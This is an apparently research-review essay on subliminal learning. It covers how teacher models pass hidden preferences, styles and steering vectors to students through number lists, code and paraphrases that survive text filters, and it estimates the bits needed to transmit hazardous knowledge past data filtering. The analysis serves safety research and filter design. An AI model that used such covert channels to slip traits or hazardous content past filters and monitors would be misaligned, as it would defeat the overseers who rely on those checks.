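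The random numbers contain no information about elephants, so all the information lies in which ones the student trains on. Once Long and Paulo had fixed the model, the numbers and the scoring method, this selection (the mask) depended only on the target animal. They tested 17 animals, and choosing one of 17 takes about 4.1 bits, whereas a free choice of 27% of about 200,000 numbers could encode up to 170,000 bits. The model's own gradients determined everything else about the mask.

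A filter that scores tokens by their effect on a model, unlike one that looks only at the text, can introduce a preference into data that had none.

The effect did not depend on a small group of special numbers. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their estimated push towards elephants, divided them into ten groups and masked one group at a time. The elephant's share rose steadily across the groups, from 1% when they masked the numbers with the strongest push towards elephants to 50% when they masked those with the strongest push against elephants. Masking more numbers strengthened the effect until the share reached 92%, with about half of the numbers masked.

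The useful numbers also differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds or data orders, so a fixed mapping from numbers to animals is unlikely. The method worked best in models that store a multi-digit number as one token. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and don't know why the method works.

### A preference in two coordinates out of 3,584

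Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, studied how widely the signal is spread inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose internal vector has 3,584 coordinates at each token. They gave a teacher a preference for cats, then used number lists to train each student to match a fixed, randomly chosen set of *k* coordinates of the teacher's last-layer vector.

| Coordinates visible to the student | Answers naming the cat |
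|---|---|
| 1 | about 6% |
| 2 to 5 | 50% to 63% |
| 500 | about 88% |
| Teacher, for comparison | 90.1% |
| Model without the preference | about 3% |

The signal must be spread over much of the vector, because if the preference depended on a few particular coordinates, two chosen at random would almost always miss them. The signal also appears to be low-dimensional, because a handful of coordinates is enough to recover most of it. This agrees with the account that a single steering vector carries most of the effect, since a fixed direction usually has some component along every coordinate.

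Two coordinates still carry many bits. These students matched the teacher's internal values directly instead of learning from sampled tokens. At about 50 tokens per list and 16 bits per value, two coordinates over 3,000 lists amount to 4.8 million bits, nearly five times the entropy ceiling for the standard set of 10,000 lists. The experiment shows that a preference occupies few dimensions, but not how much of it can pass through the numbers themselves.

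### Ordinary text and code

Li and colleagues also compared three kinds of training data, this time training on sampled tokens. The same cat-loving teacher continued number lists, wrote short replies to strings of random English words, which the researchers call gibberish, or answered medical questions. The researchers discarded any text reply that mentioned cats. Students named the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on numbers, 63.1% after gibberish and 34.3% after medical answers. The base model named it in 3.2%.

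Their explanation uses a kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes a model's output on another. They argue that varied inputs engage more of the network and so have more effect on the model's answers to unrelated questions. However, the comparison doesn't isolate variety. The medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, so the 10,000 answers were probably very repetitive, and the three kinds of reply may have differed in length.

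Another possible reason is that a factual answer leaves the teacher fewer choices. *Imprinting* (2026) counts divergence tokens in worked solutions written by two Qwen3-32B teachers, one of which tended to accept harmful requests. They made up only about 2% of all tokens, substantially less than Schrodi and colleagues had found. The paper suggests that a worked solution allows little choice of token at most positions, while a number list leaves many positions open. The most common divergence tokens were function words, punctuation and formatting symbols. None of the 40 most common for either teacher was a word about harm or safety, so a filter that searched for suspicious words would have missed them.

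Code is probably closer to worked solutions than to number lists in this respect, because syntax and the task determine so much of it. Its total signal needn't be smaller, though. If 2% of tokens diverged in the dataset of five million code tokens considered earlier, it would contain 100,000 divergence tokens. A standard set of number lists has 300,000 to 500,000 tokens, so it would contain 30,000 to 50,000 divergence tokens if 10% diverged. But both the rate for code and the information in each divergence token are guesses.

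The direct evidence on code comes mainly from Cloud's original experiments and a replication by Blank and colleagues. In the replication, a teacher with a preference for cats answered coding prompts. Blank and colleagues removed every sample containing the word "cat", then used another language model to look for subtler references. Students trained on the remaining code still acquired the preference. Adding a single steering vector reproduced most of the effect and removing it suppressed most of the effect, as with numbers.

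They found the same for paraphrases. A Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct teacher that preferred tigers paraphrased Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Students trained on its paraphrases came to prefer tigers too. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect strongest with numbers.

These experiments show that code can carry a preference, but not which tokens carry it. Likely candidates are variable names, comments and the order of independent statements, where a programmer has a choice. Names and comments also have meanings, so a preference could pass through an explicit reference that both filters missed. That is much harder to rule out in code than in three-digit numbers. The redrawing, shuffling and masking experiments all used number lists, and code has no simple equivalent of a histogram over 1,000 values, so the figure of 6,600 bits doesn't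 apply to code.

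## How many bits does it take to shift one preference?

A preference for cats takes far less information to specify than the 61,000 bits that the cat teacher's lists could hold. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals, and picking one of 16 equally likely options takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The number of bits grows slowly as options are added. Picking one of the 50,304 tokens in the Pythia vocabulary would take 15.6 bits, enough to specify a preference for almost anything with a single-token name. These counts leave out the information needed to specify how strong the preference should be.

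### The change in log-odds

The strength of a preference can also be measured in bits. If a model gives an answer with probability p, the odds of that answer are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit to their base-2 logarithm, the log-odds. Suppose a model names the owl in 1% of replies before training and in 50% afterwards. Its odds rise from 1/99 to 1, so the change is

log₂(1) − log₂(1/99) = log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6 bits.

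Someone who gave a hypothesis a 1% chance would need the same 6.6 bits of evidence to think it as likely as not.

The changes in the published experiments are about this size or smaller. Most experiments start from an answer that the model rarely gives. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) includes a case with a more common answer, pandas, which already had a probability of 17.3% in the control students.

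| Experiment | Base model or controls | Students | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, cats, prompted teacher | 2.0% | 67.7% | 6.7 bits |
| Blank and colleagues, cats, fine-tuned teacher | 2.0% | 19.2% | 3.5 bits |
| *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, pandas | 17.3% | 53.1% to 55.8% | 2.4 to 2.6 bits |

The 67.7% is an average over six training runs. Its 95% confidence interval is 49.0% to 86.4%, which corresponds to a change of 5.6 to 8.3 bits.

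Blank and colleagues ask for the favourite animal in 50 different wordings. The student trains on none of these questions, so whatever it learns from the numbers has to make the same answer more likely for all of them at once. That works because the base model already treats them as versions of one question. So the shift doesn't need a separate 6.7 bits for each wording, which would total about 330 bits.

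Log-odds measure how much a student's behaviour changed, which isn't quite the same as how much information it received, so they are best treated as an order-of-magnitude check.

### The system prompt as an upper bound

The system prompt sets a firmer limit, because it is the only difference between a prompted teacher and the base model. The cat prompt is 130 characters long and tells the model that it loves cats, that it thinks about them all the time, that they are its favourite animal and that it should imbue its answers with that love. At the compression rates given earlier for English, 0.84 to 2.07 bits per character, the prompt contains about 110 to 270 bits.

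Anyone who had the base model and those bits could rebuild the teacher exactly and generate as many number lists as they liked. The lists therefore cannot reveal more about the teacher than the prompt contains, however many of them there are. If P is the prompt and X the data,

I(P;X) ≤ H(P).

Strictly, this is an average over prompts sampled with the probabilities the compressor assigns them, but the compressed length is a fair estimate for a short, ordinary English prompt.

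Unlike the limit from the KL divergence, this one doesn't grow with the dataset. At 0.20 bits per token, the KL limit passes 130 bits after 650 tokens, or about 13 lists. From then on the prompt sets the tighter limit, and most of the evidence in the remaining 9,987 lists only confirms what an ideal observer could already have worked out. An observer who knew the prompt's template would need far fewer than 130 bits. The prompt for otters is identical apart from the animal's name, so this observer would need only the name, which brings the total back to about 4 bits.

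All of these figures apply when teacher and student share a base model. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students of four other sizes on the cat lists from the 7-billion-parameter teacher. The share of answers naming cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points, compared with +65.7 for a student the same size as the teacher. Tang and colleagues found transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, so an identical base model isn't necessary. However, only 18% of those students preferred the target animal more than every control did, and their median gain was 1.9 points. When teacher and student shared a base model, the corresponding figures were 97% and 35.3 points.

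The bound is low because the cat prompt is short. If a teacher had a watch-repair manual in its system prompt, its bound would be as large as the compressed manual. A fine-tuned teacher has no prompt to measure, so its bound would have to cover the training examples and any random choices made during training.

### A direction that the model already has

Blank and colleagues propose an explanation for how so little information can change a model's answers. They work with the residual stream, the running vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to. To measure the teacher's vector, they run the base model twice on each number prompt, once with an instruction to love cats and once with a neutral instruction. They record the activations at the marker where the answer begins, subtract the neutral run's activations from the cat run's, and average the differences over many prompts.

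The student's vector comes from a similar comparison between the fine-tuned student and the base model, with both given the neutral instruction. If training on numbers has given the student the same internal shift that the prompt gave the teacher, the two vectors should point the same way.

The student's shift largely aligns with the teacher's vector. The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, but stayed at about 0.1 for students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. After Blank and colleagues subtracted the part shared across traits, the shift and vector for the same trait remained similar, while the vectors for different traits mostly had a similarity near zero.

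To find out whether these vectors cause the preference, they tested each for sufficiency and necessity:

- **Teacher's vector, sufficiency.** They removed the system prompt, added the vector to the base model's activations while it wrote numbers, and trained students on the result. The students named the animal significantly more often than the base model did.
- **Teacher's vector, necessity.** They kept the prompt but removed the vector's direction from the teacher's activations. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.
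- **Student's vector, sufficiency.** Adding it to the untrained base model made the model name the animal much more often, with no fine-tuning at all.
- **Student's vector, necessity.** They replaced the trained student's component along this direction with the base model's component, which removed more than half of the preference.

In Qwen, adding the student's vector did not fully reproduce the preference for cats, and removing it left some of the preference in place. Most of the evidence comes from prompted teachers, but one experiment with a fine-tuned teacher gave similar results. In that experiment, adding the vector reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it eliminated over 80%.

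The account predicts which preferences can transfer. For each of the 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often the base model named the animal when steered with the teacher's vector, then trained a student on that teacher's numbers. Raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had a steering rate of 0.0%, and none of these preferences transferred. Across all the animals in Qwen, the correlation between steering and transfer was 0.75. Peacocks looked like an exception because steering worked but the student had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it named peacocks about as often as the steered base model did.

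Qwen has information about raccoons, so having the concept is not enough. The instruction to love raccoons also has to shift the model, while it writes numbers, in a direction that would make it answer "raccoon" when asked for its favourite animal. Tang and colleagues also found, in Pythia-160M, that teachers with effective steering vectors passed on more of their preference, but they could no longer detect the association after controlling for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. Steering may therefore predict transfer partly because it reflects the strength of the teacher's preference.

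The same method also passed on styles of speaking. Students trained on number lists from a teacher told to be a pirate introduced themselves as Captain Jack. Students of a teacher told to love haiku answered a question about rivers with a three-line poem. The numbers contain nothing about pirate vocabulary or the form of a haiku. The students had already learned both in earlier training, so the numbers only had to get the students to use them.

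Number lists can carry more information than this. In other experiments, Blank and colleagues gave the teacher no prompt and instead added a chosen vector to its activations. The students learned even random vectors with no recognisable meaning. Within 1,000 steps, their internal shift had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the vector. In Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, a random direction would come that close with a probability of roughly 1 in 2⁷⁵⁰, so the lists must have conveyed at least about 750 bits about the vector, several times the length of the cat prompt. The students' answers showed no corresponding trait, because the direction had no meaning for the model. How much of an arbitrary vector can be recovered from data is a separate question from how many bits it takes to shift a preference.

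So the data only need to point to something the student can already represent and act on. This also fits the finding in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) that prompted teachers could sometimes pass on a single concept, but not a phrase relating several entities, such as "AI is superior to humans".

### Students often acquire a related trait

Four bits would be enough to specify the right animal, but students often end up preferring a different one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, studied 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, with each set divided into six groups of similar items. They trained a student for each item, then measured how much the log-probability of each of the 30 possible answers had risen. They repeated this with five models and several kinds of carrier data, including number lists, Python code and worked maths solutions.

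In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 cases (56.4%), an answer from the same group as the trait gained more. For example, an emerald teacher's student could gain more for "green" than for "emerald". Picking one of 30 traits takes 4.9 bits and picking one of six groups takes 2.6, so if a student acquires the right family of colours but the wrong shade, its answers give little more than half of the information needed to identify the trait.

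An answer can gain more probability than another and still end up less likely, if it was rare to begin with. Zhao and Zhong found that for 71 of 90 teachers, Qwen students trained on sampled numbers also gave another answer a higher final probability than the teacher's preferred one. In an extreme case, the vermilion teacher's student gave 82.9% of the probability among the 30 colours to scarlet, 17.0% to red and 0.0014% to vermilion. The scarlet teacher's student gave 90.5% to scarlet and 9.4% to red, so two different teachers produced nearly the same answers. The two students may still differ more internally than in their answers.

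The specific part of a preference also appears late in training. After 43 training steps, the probability of "blue", Qwen's usual favourite colour, had fallen for 29 of the 30 colour teachers, while most other colours had gained. At that point the 30-by-30 table of changes had an effective rank of 1.09, so a single pattern described almost all of it. By the end of training, at step 471, the effective rank had risen to 4.74, close to the five dimensions that Liu and colleagues found for prompted teachers.

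Zhao and Zhong's results also support the steering account over the one based on entangled numbers. They steered the base model with each teacher's vector and compared the effects with what the students had learned from sampled numbers. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.80 across colours, cities, animals and trees. They were much lower for three measures based on entangled numbers, between −0.13 and 0.28.

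### A skill unlocked by 26 bytes

A small change can bring out more than a preference. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers to improve the mathematical performance of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in many of the owl and cat experiments. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

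W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard factorisation of W that finds its strongest directions. The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct final answers.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. This gain depends partly on how one measures the starting accuracy. In a second set of experiments with harder training problems, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and the 13-parameter update raised that to 91.8%. The gains there were clearer on harder tests. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training all 7.6 billion parameters.

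At one bit per character, 208 bits would hold about 35 words of English. That is too little to explain arithmetic, let alone how to read a word problem and plan a solution, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model already. Before the update, the model solved at least three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already stored in the weights and only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers with more working.

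Their comparisons between models also suggest that training brings out ability a model already has. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to approach their best performance, as one would expect if they had more ability to bring out. Llama improved less than Qwen, and barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make its skill easier to bring out.

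The 208 bits are the size of the finished update, not the amount of data needed to find it. The GSM8K run used about 90,000 rewards of at most one bit each, from three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which subliminal learning uses, was much less effective at this size, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues argue that this is because a supervised student has to fit every token of an example, including details that don't matter, while a reward singles out what does. A student trained on number lists has the same difficulty, since most of what it fits is sampling noise.

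Other skills also respond to small updates. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) combined TinyLoRA with distillation and kept 84% to 97% of standard LoRA's performance in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries. They measure an update by its compressed length in bits, because the base model and the update are enough to reconstruct the trained model. The same reasoning gives the prompt-length bound for the cat teacher. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to measure in bits whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or teaches a new one.

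An update that can unlock a skill may be far too small to contain one. A 26-byte update has 208 bits, so it can turn a given base model into at most 2²⁰⁸ different trained models. If the base model had no information about watch repair, and the manual contained 500,000 bits that it could not have predicted, there would be about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally plausible manuals. The update could distinguish only a vanishingly small fraction of them.

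## How many bits does a body of hazardous procedures take?

A body of procedures is much larger than a single recipe. It includes the methods themselves, the settings and materials for each, the signs that a step has gone wrong, and what to do then. A harmless stand-in is a watch-repair manual of one million words, about six times the length of the 300-page manual in the earlier examples. With six characters per word, counting the space, and one bit per character, it contains

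1,000,000 × 6 × 1 = 6 million bits,

or 750 kilobytes. At the compression rates given earlier for English, 0.84 to 2.07 bits per character, the range is 5 to 12 million bits. Six million bits is about a hundred times the 61,000 that the cat teacher's lists could hold, while picking one of 16 animals took four.

### What shrinks the manual and what doesn't

The figure of one bit per character already accounts for much of what the student knows. It comes from compressing text with a language model, which uses almost no bits to encode spelling, grammar or the end of a familiar phrase. Subtracting the student's knowledge of English from the six million bits would therefore count that knowledge twice.

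Repetition can lower the figure further. A manual that covers hundreds of watches will describe the same cleaning procedure many times, and the descriptions after the first add few bits. General knowledge also reduces the bits needed, because a student model trained on how springs behave can predict part of a procedure, such as releasing the tension in a spring before removing it. The student also doesn't need the manual's exact wording, since it could repair the watch just as well from different sentences.

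Arbitrary quantities don't shrink in this way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. General knowledge narrows it to about 500 plausible years, but picking the right one still takes about 9 bits, which reasoning can't supply. The amount of oil on a pivot is similar if the maker settled on it by trial and error.

Newer models don't seem to store more facts per parameter than older ones. Li asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and compared 100 open models by release date. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen as fast as the number needed for other abilities, accuracy should have risen by 1.29 points a month.

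Orderings and exceptions also take many bits to specify. If 20 parts could come out of a watch in any order, specifying the right order would take log₂(20!), or about 61 bits. Someone who understands mechanics could rule out many of those orders, but they would need the manual to choose among the rest. Exceptions are even harder to predict, because the general rule would lead them to expect the wrong thing.

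As an invented example, suppose the manual covers 500 types of watch, each with 100 settings worth 9 bits each, one ordering of 20 parts, and 10 exceptions. Each exception takes 6.6 bits to identify one of 100 steps and 3 bits to choose one of eight alternative actions. That comes to about 1,060 bits per type, or 530,000 for the whole manual. Removing the prose and everything the student could work out would shrink the manual by more than 90%, but the remainder would still be five to nine times the KL limit for the number lists.

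If a filter let most of a procedure through, however, the student might lack only one setting, which takes 9 bits to specify. That is little more than the change in log-odds for cats. The amount of information that has to pass from the teacher therefore depends on how thorough the filter was.

### How much knowledge fits in a parameter

To measure how much a model can store, researchers need facts whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They chose these at random, except for the place of work, which follows from the employer. There are 12 × 28 × 200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and two pronouns, so each person is worth

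log₂(12 × 28 × 200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits.

By this measure, the six million bits of the repair manual equal the biographies of about 126,000 people.

The wording of each biography takes up nearly as many bits as the facts. A program wrote each one by choosing among 50 templates for every fact and shuffling the six sentences, and those choices amount to about 43 bits. A student that learned only the facts would have everything worth knowing about the person.

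Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on the biographies. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the fewest bits it must have stored, then divided by its number of parameters. Models trained on 1,000 statements of each fact stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models trained on 100 statements of each fact stored about 1 bit. The wording usually changed from one statement of a fact to the next.

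In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens, which can only be memorised because they contain no pattern to learn. They enlarged the dataset until a model could memorise no more, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is higher than the figure for biographies, perhaps partly because they counted every bit of the random strings, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts and not what the models had learned about the sentences around them.

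At these rates, the manual would fit in 1.7 to 6 million parameters. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7.6 billion, so it has enough capacity to store the manual in less than 0.1% of its weights.

More recent work suggests that models may be able to store even more. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and tuned the training settings for each model size. Over datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If each parameter held a fixed number of bits, the width would have to grow much faster. They argue that earlier studies didn't train for long enough to see this. But these were tiny models with a single layer, and their table of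 word vectors, which also holds parameters, grew with the number of facts. The result may not carry over to large models.

Li instead uses the range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy on obscure facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. A size estimated from that trend can be three times too large or too small, so it gives only a rough idea of how much a model has stored.

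### Even plain statements need many repetitions

The number of exposures is a much tighter constraint than the number of parameters. At about 1.3 tokens per word, one exposure to the million-word manual takes 1.3 million tokens, a hundred take 130 million, and a thousand take 1.3 billion. The standard set of number lists has about half a million tokens. These counts also assume that the text states each fact directly, which number lists never do.

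A large pretrained student would probably need fewer exposures than the models of Allen-Zhu and Li, which had to learn English and the biographies at the same time. But those models had unusually clean data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk text for every useful one, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20 in models with 100 exposures and by a factor of 1.3 in models with 1,000. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold, so much of the difficulty lies in recognising which text is worth storing, and a student that trains on number lists gets no such marker.

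### An answer key is far smaller than a manual

A common way to check whether a model has hazardous knowledge is a multiple-choice test. WMDP is a public test with four options per question, and it covers knowledge related to hazards without being dangerous in itself. Picking one of four equally likely options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. O'Brien and colleagues used a set of 868 biology questions from WMDP, which has an answer key of

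868 × 2 = 1,736 bits,

or 217 bytes. Another set of theirs has 1,076 questions, and its key is 2,152 bits. The number lists could in principle hold either key many times over, though not the repair manual.

A partial score takes even less. To answer a fraction *a* of four-option questions correctly, where chance gives a quarter, a student needs at least

2 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3 bits per question,

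where h(a) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *a*. For a score of 50% this is 0.21 bits, or about 180 bits for all 868 questions. That is about as much as the system prompt that made a teacher love cats. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the full biology test.

A student can also score well without any of the answer key. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology test, and that rule fits in a short sentence. They reduced the problem by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left the 868 questions. They also added documents with false information about the subject to the training data, expecting this to lower the scores of filtered models, but it often raised them. They suspect that the documents taught the models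 enough of the vocabulary to exploit hints in the questions.

Test scores can still be useful. If an examiner draws new questions at random from the repair manual and a student answers 95% of them correctly, the student almost certainly knows most of what such questions can cover. But that reasoning fails if the student could have obtained the answers or could guess them from how the options look. Even a fair score shows only that the student can recognise correct statements. To carry out a repair, the student must also know the order of the steps, the settings for each and how to notice mistakes, without four options to choose from.

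### Counting the bits that fine-tuning absorbs

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, published in January 2026, proposes a more direct measure of what a student learns. Excess Description Length (EDL) estimates how many bits a model learns from its training examples, counting only the information that helps it predict new examples of the same kind.

Each training example has a question and an answer. Before any training, the student assigns the first answer some probability p. Transmitting that answer with a code based on the student's predictions takes log₂(1/p) bits. The student then trains on the example and predicts the next answer, which usually takes slightly fewer bits. The total number of bits over one pass through the data is the description length of the answers.

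Some of that total would remain however well the student had learned, because some answers are unpredictable. To remove this part, the experimenter finishes training the student and measures its average cost on new test examples. With n training examples,

EDL = (total cost of the training answers) − n × (average cost of a test answer).

Suppose encoding five answers takes 9, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits as the student reaches them in training, and the trained student averages 2 bits per answer on new questions. The total is 25 bits. Five answers would still take 5 × 2 = 10 bits after training, so the EDL is 25 − 10 = 15 bits.

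When the knowledge consists of arbitrary facts, EDL depends on the choice of test questions. If the answers are random and those in the test are unrelated to those in training, EDL is about zero, even if the student has memorised every training answer. The oil settings in the repair manual, for example, would count only if the test questions covered the same watches as the training data, in new words.

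EDL also gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose knowing about an exception saves 10 bits on the one repair in a thousand that it affects. That lowers the average test loss by only 0.01 bits, but a repairer who didn't know about the exception might ruin the watch. So a student with a low EDL may still have learned something important.

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit on average, so the limits on carrier data hold even though, as the paper argues, a single surprising answer can provide much more. For example, if 1,024 rules are equally likely and only one of them predicts "yes", a "yes" identifies the rule and provides 10 bits. But "yes" comes up only once in 1,024 times, and a "no" provides almost no information, so the average is about 0.01 bits.

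### Signs of elicitation and teaching

The same paper uses EDL to distinguish elicitation, which strengthens what a model can already do, from teaching, which adds what it lacks. It predicts different patterns for the two:

| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the dataset grows | Falls from the start | Can rise before it falls |
| Total EDL for a given improvement | Small | Large |
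| Bits per trainable parameter at which LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning | About 0.01 to 0.1 | More than about 1 |

EDL per example can rise during teaching because a student may need several pieces of knowledge before any of them is much use. It can also take many examples to collect the pieces. If a manual has 10,000 separate facts and each example states one at random, a student needs about 98,000 examples on average to see every fact at least once. Learning the answer format can disturb the pattern early on, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer itself.

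If each trainable parameter stores one bit, the manual would need about six million parameters. A rank-8 LoRA adapter adds 64,000 parameters for each 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, so adapting about 94 such matrices would be enough. A model with seven billion parameters has roughly 200 large weight matrices, so even a small adapter probably has room for the manual, if the training data could convey its contents.

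*Bits That Count* (2026) tests these predictions on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and a single example often brought out much of a model's ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counts trained parameters instead of bits. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, slightly less than the answer key.

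When a model already has related knowledge, training can elicit that knowledge instead of teaching it from scratch. The EDL paper previews an experiment in which models that had first learned multiplication in one form needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn a related task. A filtered student that still has partial knowledge of a subject might similarly need less information to learn the rest. EDL would be harder to apply to number lists, because it would measure how well the student had learned to predict the teacher's numbers, including habits unrelated to the manual, such as ending a list early.

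### How much text filtered models needed

Experiments on models trained on filtered data show how much directly relevant text they need to make up for the missing knowledge, compared with a model trained the same way without the filter.

| Experiment | Model size | Missing subject | Relevant text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to hazards | 305 million tokens | Resisted throughout |
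| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model's loss |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model's loss |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens | Matched the unfiltered model's loss |

The second row comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on Wikipedia. The lower figure is for a filter that removed only biology articles, and the higher one is for a filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. A model that learned biology and then underwent unlearning needed only 13 million tokens to recover.

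In 2026, Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their own, smaller models, using medicine as the harmless stand-in. Suppression means that, besides filtering out medical text, they repeatedly trained the model during pretraining to predict such text badly. Suppression raised the amount of text needed about twentyfold, but even the higher figure is far below those of the other two groups.

The likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical research papers after fine-tuning on papers of the same kind. The unfiltered model had read about medicine mostly on educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how research papers are written. In Shilov's experiment, the biology articles were in the same style as the rest of Wikipedia, so a filtered model had less to gain from learning the style. A hundred thousand tokens is only about 75,000 words,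 less than one medical textbook. A filtered model that predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered one has not necessarily regained the same knowledge.

Recovering the removed knowledge also takes more text when the filter is more thorough. Rathi and Radford compared removing whole medical documents with removing individual medical tokens. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took 1.5 times as much medical text after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after token removal. Before any fine-tuning, the model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

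Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) caution in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that slow relearning doesn't by itself show that information is missing, because relearning speed also depends on other properties of the model. The token counts therefore measure how much training a model needed to relearn the material under particular conditions, and can't be converted directly into the number of bits a filter removed.

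Even so, the amounts of text are very large compared with the number lists. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, all about the missing subject, were two passes through about 150 million. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that text holds about 600 million bits, about 10,000 times the KL limit of 61,000 bits for the cat teacher's lists. When O'Brien and colleagues instead fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, the models' scores on the hazard-related questions did not change. But that text didn't come from a teacher with the missing knowledge, so the experiment doesn't test whether a teacher's own output could raise the scores.

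## How much of the signal does training on sampled tokens recover?

Carrier data can contain information that a student never learns. To measure how much a student misses, researchers need a teacher whose difference from the base model is easy to compare with what the student learned. A system prompt is hard to use for this, because the prompt is text and the student's version of it is a change in billions of weights. A steering vector is much easier to use, because the student can learn a vector of the same kind and researchers can compare the two lists of numbers directly.

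### Fitting a vector to number lists

In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt built their teachers by training a vector that made a model answer questions with a chosen word or phrase, such as "owl". They then added the vector to the activations in most of the model's layers while it wrote lists of three-digit numbers. Each list could run to 100 tokens, so 10,000 lists contain up to a million tokens, at least twice as many as the standard set.

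To find out how precisely the numbers encode the vector, they froze a copy of the base model and added one new vector that started close to zero. They trained only this vector, its strength and the range of layers it acted on to predict 10,000 of the teacher's lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the trained vector and the original. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

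| Model | Average similarity, nine animals | Lowest and highest animal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 0.75 | 0.59 and 0.86 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.68 | 0.64 and 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.49 and 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.45 and 0.60 |

Vectors fitted to lists from an unsteered model had a similarity near zero. Training recovered whole phrases about as well as animals on average, but the results varied more. In Qwen, the similarity was 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" and 0.16 for a sentence about the world ending.

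Morgulis and Hewitt also turned the fitted vectors back into words. They added each vector to the model at increasing strengths, asked short neutral questions such as "Who are you?", and had GPT-4o guess from the answers what the vector stood for. Another language model scored the guesses from 0 to 3. A score above 2 generally means the guess identifies the original word or phrase. For DeepSeek, the guesses for every animal averaged at least 2.88. One Qwen vector made the model repeat the false sentence "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", although the average similarity for that sentence was only 0.42.

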